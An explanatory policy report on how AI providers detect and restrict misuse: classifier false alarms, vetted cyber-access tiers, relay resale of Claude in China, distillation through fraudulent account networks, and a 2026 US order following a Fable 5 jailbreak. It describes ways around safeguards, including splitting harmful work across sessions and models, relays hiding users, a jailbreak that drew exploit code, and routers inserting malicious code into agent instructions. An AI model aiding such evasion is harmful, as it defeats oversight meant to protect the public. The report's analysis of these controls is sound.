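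Figures for serious misuse are much smaller. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

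Users appealed to Anthropic 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. According to figures the campaign group No AI Lockout took from Anthropic's page, the company overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals in the previous half-year, about 3%. Neither percentage is an error rate, because someone who opens accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal, while an honest user may give up or fail to get a proper review.

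A recruiter of security specialists complained on OpenAI's forum that the company had banned their account after they pasted in job applicants' résumés (*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*). OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter. Nobody has verified the story, but a classifier could plausibly flag a résumé full of attack techniques as abuse.

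Tests give a better idea of the classifiers' accuracy. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for the earlier model. SecureBio used test questions, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

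A provider can choose where to set this balance. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but only in the categories where false alarms are rarest.

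### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if violators are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to violators. Its detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Banning every flagged account would cut off about 105 innocent customers for each violator. Having an investigator spend 20 minutes on each account instead would take about 3,400 hours in total.

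Suppose a slower, more careful model then reviews the flagged accounts and confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. Investigators examine the accounts the model confirmed, and they confirm 95% of the remaining true alarms and 1% of the remaining false ones.

| After this stage | Violators still flagged | Innocent accounts still flagged | Violators' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
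| Detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second model | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| Investigators | 81 | 2 | 98% |

The investigators have to review fewer than 300 accounts, and the provider wrongly bans only two customers. But 19 violators escape, five missed at the first stage and the rest at later stages.

The improvement depends on the stages making different mistakes. If the same words in a résumé mislead both models, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. If it confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, the investigators would have to review 2,000 innocent accounts. OpenAI tries to limit this problem in biology by training the main model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

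Requiring several flags before acting also protects ordinary users. Suppose each harmless conversation has a 0.38% chance of a false alarm, equal to the increase in refusals in the 2025 test. A user with 100 conversations a month would then have a 32% chance of at least one false alarm, but only a 0.7% chance of three or more. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not for someone paid to test networks by breaking into them, because the same work may set off the same alarm every day.

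The number of false alarms is also a good reason to start with mild responses. Delaying answers to 10,000 innocent customers by a few seconds is a nuisance, but banning those customers could stop some of their businesses from working.

### What the provider cannot see

A security tester and a criminal can ask for the same program in the same words. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and "under what authorization", which may not be clear from the request. The same problem arises in biology, where making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

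Users sometimes reveal their purpose. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that asked ChatGPT to write and polish its work reports. But a provider can't count on attackers being so careless.

A user can also divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless on their own. OpenAI plans for users who spread these steps across sessions, accounts and products. Its monitor for models that act outside their instructions cannot build a complete record, because some requests carry no identifier linking them to earlier ones. A monitor for misuse would have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described attackers using different AI models for different parts of their work, so that no one company sees the whole project.

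Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. OpenAI still checks those requests as they arrive and can block suspicious ones, but investigators can't read them later or search them with improved detectors.

If a cloud company hosts the model, the host may have the records of its use instead of the developer, as AWS does for some Claude models. On Google's cloud, customers can turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which places fewer restrictions on vetted security workers, requires them to turn on this sharing.

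The provider also can't see what customers do with the answers. GTG-20006 kept its finished malware on disposable servers, and its victims' computers downloaded it from there.

### Permission for a particular use

Programmes that give vetted users more access are the nearest thing AI companies have to a licence for a use. Anthropic's programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users |
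|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A company's in-house testing team applying for the Red Team tier must provide evidence of the company's security programme and the team's skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. Anthropic still prohibits activities such as extortion and election interference in every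 tier.

By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. It may use Claude to test a client's network if its own staff review the results and the client never sends requests to the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's clients send requests to the model. These limits keep a vetted firm from passing its access on to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

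OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the Blue tier gives defenders general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards, while the Red tier gives them models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that since September 2026, individual members have also needed a physical security key or similar device to sign in. This makes a stolen password less useful, which matters because a trusted account is especially valuable to an attacker.

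Vetting greatly affects what a customer can do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a separate test with a wider range of cyber requests, the model fully completed only 3.5% even under Daybreak Blue, so approval does not remove the limits on other work.

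These programmes resemble export licences because they tie permission to an approved customer and a particular kind of work. They also share a weakness. The provider can check a tester's certificates but mostly has to trust what the tester says about who owns the next target. Anthropic can watch what the customer does and withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation. But the company that sells the service also writes the rules and judges the applicants. An applicant it turns down can reapply after seven days.

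The programmes can also exclude honest users. OpenAI offers its biology programme only to organisations. In a forum post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher with an individual subscription complained that the limits affected half of their work and that they could not apply to the programme as an individual.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Records detailed enough to reconstruct GTG-20006's operation could also reveal an honest company's source code or a patient's questions about a diagnosis. A drug company might worry that its requests show which compounds it is studying. Any stored record can leak, and police or courts may demand it. A software company may also see the AI developer as a competitor and prefer not to show it unfinished products.

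One reply is that software does most of the checking, so people read very little. In the invented example, the second model cuts the number of accounts that investigators read from about 10,000 to fewer than 300. This is a real gain for privacy, but about 200 of the accounts they still read belong to innocent customers.

Providers can also study use in aggregate. A model can summarise conversations, leaving out names and other identifying details, and software can group similar summaries and discard groups small enough to identify someone. Analysts might then learn that several thousand conversations involved a new type of scam without reading any of them. This helps a provider notice new kinds of misuse, but it must return to individual accounts to ban anyone. Analysts may also miss a careful attacker working alone, whose conversations may fall into a discarded group.

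A promise not to keep customers' requests protects trade secrets better, but it removes evidence that investigators need. Anthropic therefore requires members of its cyber programme to accept data retention, except for internal work by organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. Security firms often hold their clients' secrets, so the requirement may deter some of the customers the programme is meant to help.

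Anthropic is developing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock will have to use it to join the cyber programme. Keeping the data with customers would reduce the risk of a leak at Anthropic, but investigators would still need a way to read it without a customer's cooperation, because that customer might be breaking the rules.

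## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and the resale of Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. Some of these companies kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud providers and employees' personal subscriptions. Many other people in China buy access from resellers that hide the user from Anthropic. Resale undermines restrictions on who can use Claude much more than restrictions on what they can ask it to do.

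### From where a customer is to who owns it

Anthropic's earlier rule restricted access by location. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud allowed customers and their users to use the models only in supported countries. China was not one of them, but a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy access there.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally closed this route by extending the ban to any organisation whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if it uses Claude through a foreign subsidiary. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude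 to develop competing models.

An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

The word "indirectly" leaves a question open. Suppose a holding company in Dubai owns 60% of a Singapore software company, and a Chinese company owns 70% of the holding company. One method multiplies the two stakes:

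0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42%.

That is below the 50% threshold. The other method treats each link separately. The Chinese company can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in the Singapore company, so the Singapore company counts as majority Chinese-owned. US sanctions law traces ownership this way.

Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for indirect stakes, but it treats majority ownership as only one example of control. The Chinese company here controls both links in the ownership chain, so the ban almost certainly applies even though multiplying the stakes gives only 42%.

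Other ownership structures are less clear:

| Who owns the Singapore company | Stakes multiplied | Traced link by link | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company, through 70% of a firm that owns 60% | 42% | Majority | Almost certainly |
| Three Chinese companies with 20% each | 60% | 60% | Yes, if Anthropic adds the stakes together |
| A Chinese company with 49% directly, plus 40% of the firm that owns the other 51% | 69.4% | 49% | Depends on the method |
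| A Chinese company with 45%, and thousands of small investors | 45% | 45% | Possibly, because 45% may be enough for control |

A test based on control is harder to evade than one based on a fixed ownership percentage, since a company can't escape it just by selling a few shares. It is also harder to apply, because Anthropic needs to know who owns the customer, who owns those owners and how they vote, and many countries do not publish that information.

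### How Chinese companies kept using Claude

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, had given its employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. It also reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks, and that some companies' foreign subsidiaries used Claude through cloud providers, including Microsoft's Azure. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), these practices breached Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law.

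Anthropic wrote the ownership rule for cases like Ant's. Checking the Singapore entity's shareholders would probably have revealed its parent, so Anthropic either did not check or did not act on what it found. ByteDance's arrangement is harder to detect, because the customer on record is an individual engineer and the reimbursement appears only in ByteDance's accounts. Five employees said the company does not help them get access but began reimbursing subscriptions this year, according to now Finance's *Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude*. When customers reach Claude through Azure, Anthropic depends partly on Microsoft's checks.

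Because the ban is a contract term, Anthropic can close accounts or sue, but it can't expect the police to help. When Chinese firms got around the ban, Anthropic expanded its detection systems and shut down accounts that broke the rules, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. It also targeted services that relay requests from China through foreign accounts.

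Users discovered hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag people in China or with links to a Chinese AI developer. An Anthropic employee said the code was a March experiment to prevent account abuse and copying, and that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. The Decoder's article *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code and delete all Claude models after these reports. Alibaba's ban may work better than Anthropic's because an employer can inspect its employees' work computers.

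### OpenAI's and Google's rules

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are also not officially available in mainland China, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Real Money, Fake Models* that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from unsupported countries. These rules depend on location. Semafor described Anthropic as the first US AI company to refuse sales because of majority Chinese ownership, in *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Under a rule based on location alone, the Singapore company in the example could buy access like any other local business.

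Anthropic also seems to enforce its rule more strictly than OpenAI does. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally use ChatGPT if they disguise their location, whereas Claude users often report sudden suspensions despite similar precautions. Complaints on social media can't establish how often this happens. But people who are likely to lose their own accounts have a reason to pay someone else for a working one, and the article links the growth of the underground market to the contest between Anthropic's enforcement and users' efforts to evade it.

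### The market in relayed access

Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". These relays receive a customer's request, send it to the AI company under an account they control, and pass back the answer. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a layered market in which some people supply accounts, others run relays, and others buy access wholesale and resell it. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies. If Anthropic shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers can move to another.

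Relays in this market often charge 1 renminbi for tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) that cost $1 from Anthropic. At about 7 renminbi to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 85%. Some of the discount comes from splitting flat-rate subscriptions, which cost much less than the same use billed by the token. A relay that splits a $200 monthly subscription and collects 14 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens must get about $1,400 worth of tokens from the subscription to break even.

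If it yields less, the relay needs another source of profit. Some relays may use accounts bought with stolen credit cards. Others may substitute a cheaper model or sell records of their customers' conversations, which are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from selling these records, but Qian notes that nobody has verified this.

The evidence is better on whether unofficial services substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services that had been used in 187 academic papers. The team tested three of them, which offered OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models, by comparing the style of their answers with that of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 (45.83%) did not match the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official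 API and about 37% through the unofficial services.

Only some of these results point to substitution. The Gemini offerings that did badly on the medical questions passed the identity test, so the services may have run the real model with less time to reason. Two GPT-5 offerings matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. A model that small should have done far worse, which casts doubt on those two matches.

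*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays selling newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Six relays showed differences in both rounds, which were 11 to 18 days apart. The sample included only relays that had an English interface and accepted ordinary card or PayPal payment, so it probably missed many that serve Chinese customers.

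Five of the relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. If the official price is $5 per million tokens, a 10,000-token request costs 5 cents from the provider. A relay with an 85% discount that reports 70,000 tokens for the same request would charge 5.25 cents, so the customer would save nothing.

Customers also take security risks, because intermediaries can alter the instructions an AI agent sends to other software. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined such intermediaries. One of 28 paid services and eight of 400 free ones inserted malicious code, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Wu and colleagues found no such insertions in 3,332 responses, but their requests were simple and might not have triggered an attack.

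Regional bans explain only part of the demand for resold access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) reports 513 open-source projects that turn free AI services into unofficial APIs, 93% of them created in 2026. DeepSeek and Qwen, which are Chinese and available in China, were among the most common sources, so saving money is evidently a motive even where no ban applies. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could read, 50 restricted redistribution and 48 restricted account sharing, so contract terms alone have not prevented resale.

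### What a relay hides from Anthropic

When a relay actually supplies Claude to users in China, the model still runs on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and classifiers can still block a request for ransomware. So Qian goes too far in arguing that the relay, and not the American company, controls the model's operation for these users. But the relay does hide who sent the request, where they are and what else they have asked for. Limits based on the content of a single request therefore survive resale fairly well, while ownership rules and checks on a customer's past behaviour do not.

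Stricter identity checks offer only limited protection. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that middlemen recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks for others. The recruits may not know what others will do in their name, and criminals can reuse their details for fraud.

Attackers also use the resale market. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. These statements do not show how many attackers used resold access, or whether the models they reached were American.

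### Account networks used to copy Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic gave the most detailed account of large-scale resale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, and gave a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

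That is an average of about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a cap on each account would not have stopped the copying. Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of accounts were making similar requests. In one case, a network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

The AI developers did not necessarily own the networks. Qian criticises both Anthropic and an April 2026 White House memo for treating the networks as something a few Chinese labs had set up to copy American models, when they also serve a much larger market. The criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which wrote that the labs used commercial services that resell access. But the larger market matters for enforcement, because closing a network also cuts off its other customers, whose demand gives someone a reason to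 build a replacement.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each accusation and had traced some accounts to particular employees. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the accusations. None of the three developers had responded when TechInformed reported the story. Fortune (2026) asked how far the accusations differed from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a developer does it to its own models, but objects to false accounts and the use of Claude to train a competitor.

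The MiniMax case shows the value and the limits of monitoring. Anthropic detected the copying before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could refuse further requests, but MiniMax kept the answers it already had. The disclosure in February evidently did not end the problem, since The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another massive copying campaign in June.

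### Duties for resellers

Resale needs Anthropic's approval, and the commercial terms of Anthropic hold a customer's own users, as well as the customer, to its list of supported regions. An approval could come with further duties:

| Duty | What it could prevent | Who loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of each customer's identity and owners | Sales to hidden customers, unless their papers are false | The reseller, which pays for the checks and loses customers who dislike them |
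| Allow audits | Resellers keeping false records | The reseller and the AI company, which both need staff for the audit |
| Limit volume until a customer proves its identity | Copying on a large scale | The reseller and the AI company, through lost sales |
| Accept liability for prohibited sales | Resellers ignoring obvious warnings | The reseller, and honest customers if it raises prices |

Even an honest reseller may not know where its users are. *State of AI* (2026), which studied traffic through the legitimate intermediary OpenRouter, assigned users to regions by billing location. It acknowledged that some customers pay through third parties and that one company's account may cover staff in several countries. Resellers would therefore have to provide information about the end user along with billing records, much as Planet Labs required of resellers ordering new satellite images.

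A volume limit would need to apply to the end user's total across all accounts. For example, a reseller could allow a new customer 10,000 exchanges a month and ask for ownership documents before allowing more. Most students would never reach the limit, while a lab that wanted 13 million exchanges in a month would need 1,300 such customers. The lab could still find that many, but the reseller would be much more likely to notice.

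Liability gives a reseller a reason to look, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose a reseller earns $100,000 a year in profit on $500,000 of sales to a customer it suspects of being a front. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the penalty is twice the value of the sales, as in the 2024 cloud proposal, the expected penalty is:

0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000.

The reseller does better by keeping the customer. Dropping the customer would be better only if the chance of discovery were above 10%. Audits would raise that chance, so liability and audits work much better together than separately.

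Anthropic's financial interest in enforcing the ban depends on how the reseller pays. If a relay shares out a flat-rate subscription or uses stolen cards, Anthropic bears the computing costs and saves money by closing the account. If a respectable reseller pays full price for a large hidden customer, Anthropic stands to lose revenue by asking who the customer is. It accepted such losses when it introduced the ownership rule. A cloud company has less reason to accept them, because it would give up sales to enforce another company's policy.

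These duties can bind only a reseller with something to lose. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services in their study, and four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote. Nobody can audit an operator they can't identify, and an operator who expects to disappear has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Chinese rules require AI services to register, so China could act against relays on its own territory, but Qian judges that the government has little interest in blocking developers' access to advanced American models.

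Strict duties could push some customers to the relays, which ask for no ownership papers and charge 85% less than an approved reseller charging the full price. Duties would still be worthwhile for large corporate customers, which generally want invoices, reliable service and some data protection. For individuals, Anthropic probably has to rely on making relays expensive to run, by closing accounts quickly and reducing the gap between its subscription and token prices.

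### What the ban achieves when Chinese models are available

A buyer cut off from Claude can switch to a Chinese open-weight model, and how much capability the buyer loses depends on the task. In the July 2026 simulated attack described earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got about halfway through on average and completed one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models completed six or seven in ten.

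One reading is that the gap is large enough to make a ban worthwhile. The completion rate is probably the better measure, since getting halfway into a network may be of little use to an attacker, and the closed models completed the attack six or seven times as often. The other reading is that anyone can now download a model that sometimes completes such an attack, and a ban on Claude cannot change that.

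The following illustration combines this gap with imperfect enforcement. Suppose a ban keeps 90% of restricted users away from Claude. For the simulated attack, Kimi K3 offers about 15% of the success rate of the best closed models (1 ÷ 6.5), so the ban would remove:

0.9 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.765, or about 77% of what those users could otherwise do.

If an open model does 95% as well at translating documents, the same ban with the same enforcement removes only 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The ban would hardly affect most everyday work. The first figure is also too high for ordinary customers, because the evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards.

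Demand for Claude in China is further evidence of a gap. People put up with unreliable relays and risk losing their data when they could use Chinese models freely, which suggests that they consider Claude better. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of them pay only about 15% of the official price and might not pay full price. ByteDance's reimbursements are stronger evidence, because ByteDance develops its own models and was still willing to pay for Claude.

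Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models draws attention to Chinese alternatives. He was writing about the US government's order of June 2026, but his point also applies to the ownership ban. Chinese-owned companies that lose Claude become customers, testers and contributors for Chinese developers. Companies elsewhere may also prefer a model that no American company can withdraw.

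Anthropic replies that the substitutes are partly its own work, because the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities copied from American models. If so, a successful ban would deny access to Claude now and also slow the improvement of its competitors. The number of exchanges does not settle whether Anthropic is right, because it does not measure how much the copied answers improved any model.

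If the gap grew after Anthropic closed the account networks, that would support its argument, but other causes would be hard to rule out. The new US restriction on renting AI chips, for example, could slow the same developers at the same time.

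## The June 2026 US order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The order resembled shutter control, but satellite companies agree to shutter control when they take their licences, and Anthropic had no such licence. Commerce relied on export law, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers people who use a model without receiving a copy.

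### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, federal officials learned of the research from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and later gave Anthropic less than ninety minutes to comply with the order.

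Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood from conversations with officials that it was about the jailbreak.

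The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit.

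If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But the safeguards had still let through something Anthropic meant them to block, and officials could reasonably worry that someone who had found a small gap would find a larger one.

### Why Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners

Export law treats people as foreign unless they are US citizens or lawful permanent residents, and companies as foreign unless they are incorporated in the United States. Anthropic normally checks where customers are and, since 2025, whether a Chinese company controls them. Neither check reveals nationality, so neither would distinguish a German engineer in Boston with an American credit card from an American colleague.

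Business accounts made the problem worse, because one account can serve a whole company. Suppose 5% of workers at American companies are foreign nationals under this definition, spread at random. The chance that a company with 50 users has at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

Anthropic would have had to cut off nearly every such company or rely on each one to screen out its own foreign employees. Even screening might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents that send requests on their behalf.

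The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It had started asking some users for photo ID in April, but a driving licence does not prove citizenship. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which Rozenshtein thought might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

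Nationality was a poor basis for controlling a jailbreak. Even if Anthropic had been able to separate its users perfectly by nationality, American criminals could have kept using the technique, and legitimate foreign users such as a Canadian hospital would have lost the model.

### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers lost some capability rather than the whole service. But companies whose software sent requests to Fable 5 had to redirect them to another model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether their contracts, data rules and testing requirements allowed the switch. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

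One customer, the litigation software maker Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

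By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the access-based control on foreigners ended, all users were therefore under a tighter use-based control.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details. It is therefore unclear which promises were conditions of the return, or what would happen if Anthropic broke one.

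### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

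Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Either way, there must be an export for Commerce to control, such as sending a copy of a model's parameters to Paris. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave the parameters to a French engineer in San Francisco, that could count as an export to France. But when someone uses Fable 5, they send a prompt and get an answer, and the parameters stay on the provider's machines.

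Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might treat as the export:

- **The parameters.** This is the best fit with existing law, but it would restrict only the few foreigners who can reach them, mainly Anthropic's employees.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. Most answers contain nothing of the kind.
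- **Access to the running model.** This would cover every foreign user, as the order did, but export controls have not traditionally applied to the remote use of American software. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether ordinary access counts as an export. In 2016, BIS explained that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough.

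The government could reply that a model's answers do reveal the technology, because a competitor can train a copy of the model on enough of them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. The government's argument is reasonable when applied to a network that collects millions of answers, but weak when applied to someone who asks Fable 5 to debug a website.

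The order's reach is also hard to reconcile with the regulation on military intelligence, which covers a short list of countries. Commerce could argue that a Chinese or Russian intelligence service might use a front in any country, as the resale market for Claude suggests. But that reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

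Commerce's power therefore looks fairly secure over the parameters but doubtful over ordinary use. Legion's lawsuit could have tested this, but the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the judge with nothing to cancel. In its November rule on renting AI chips, BIS avoided the question by controlling shipments of the chips instead.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

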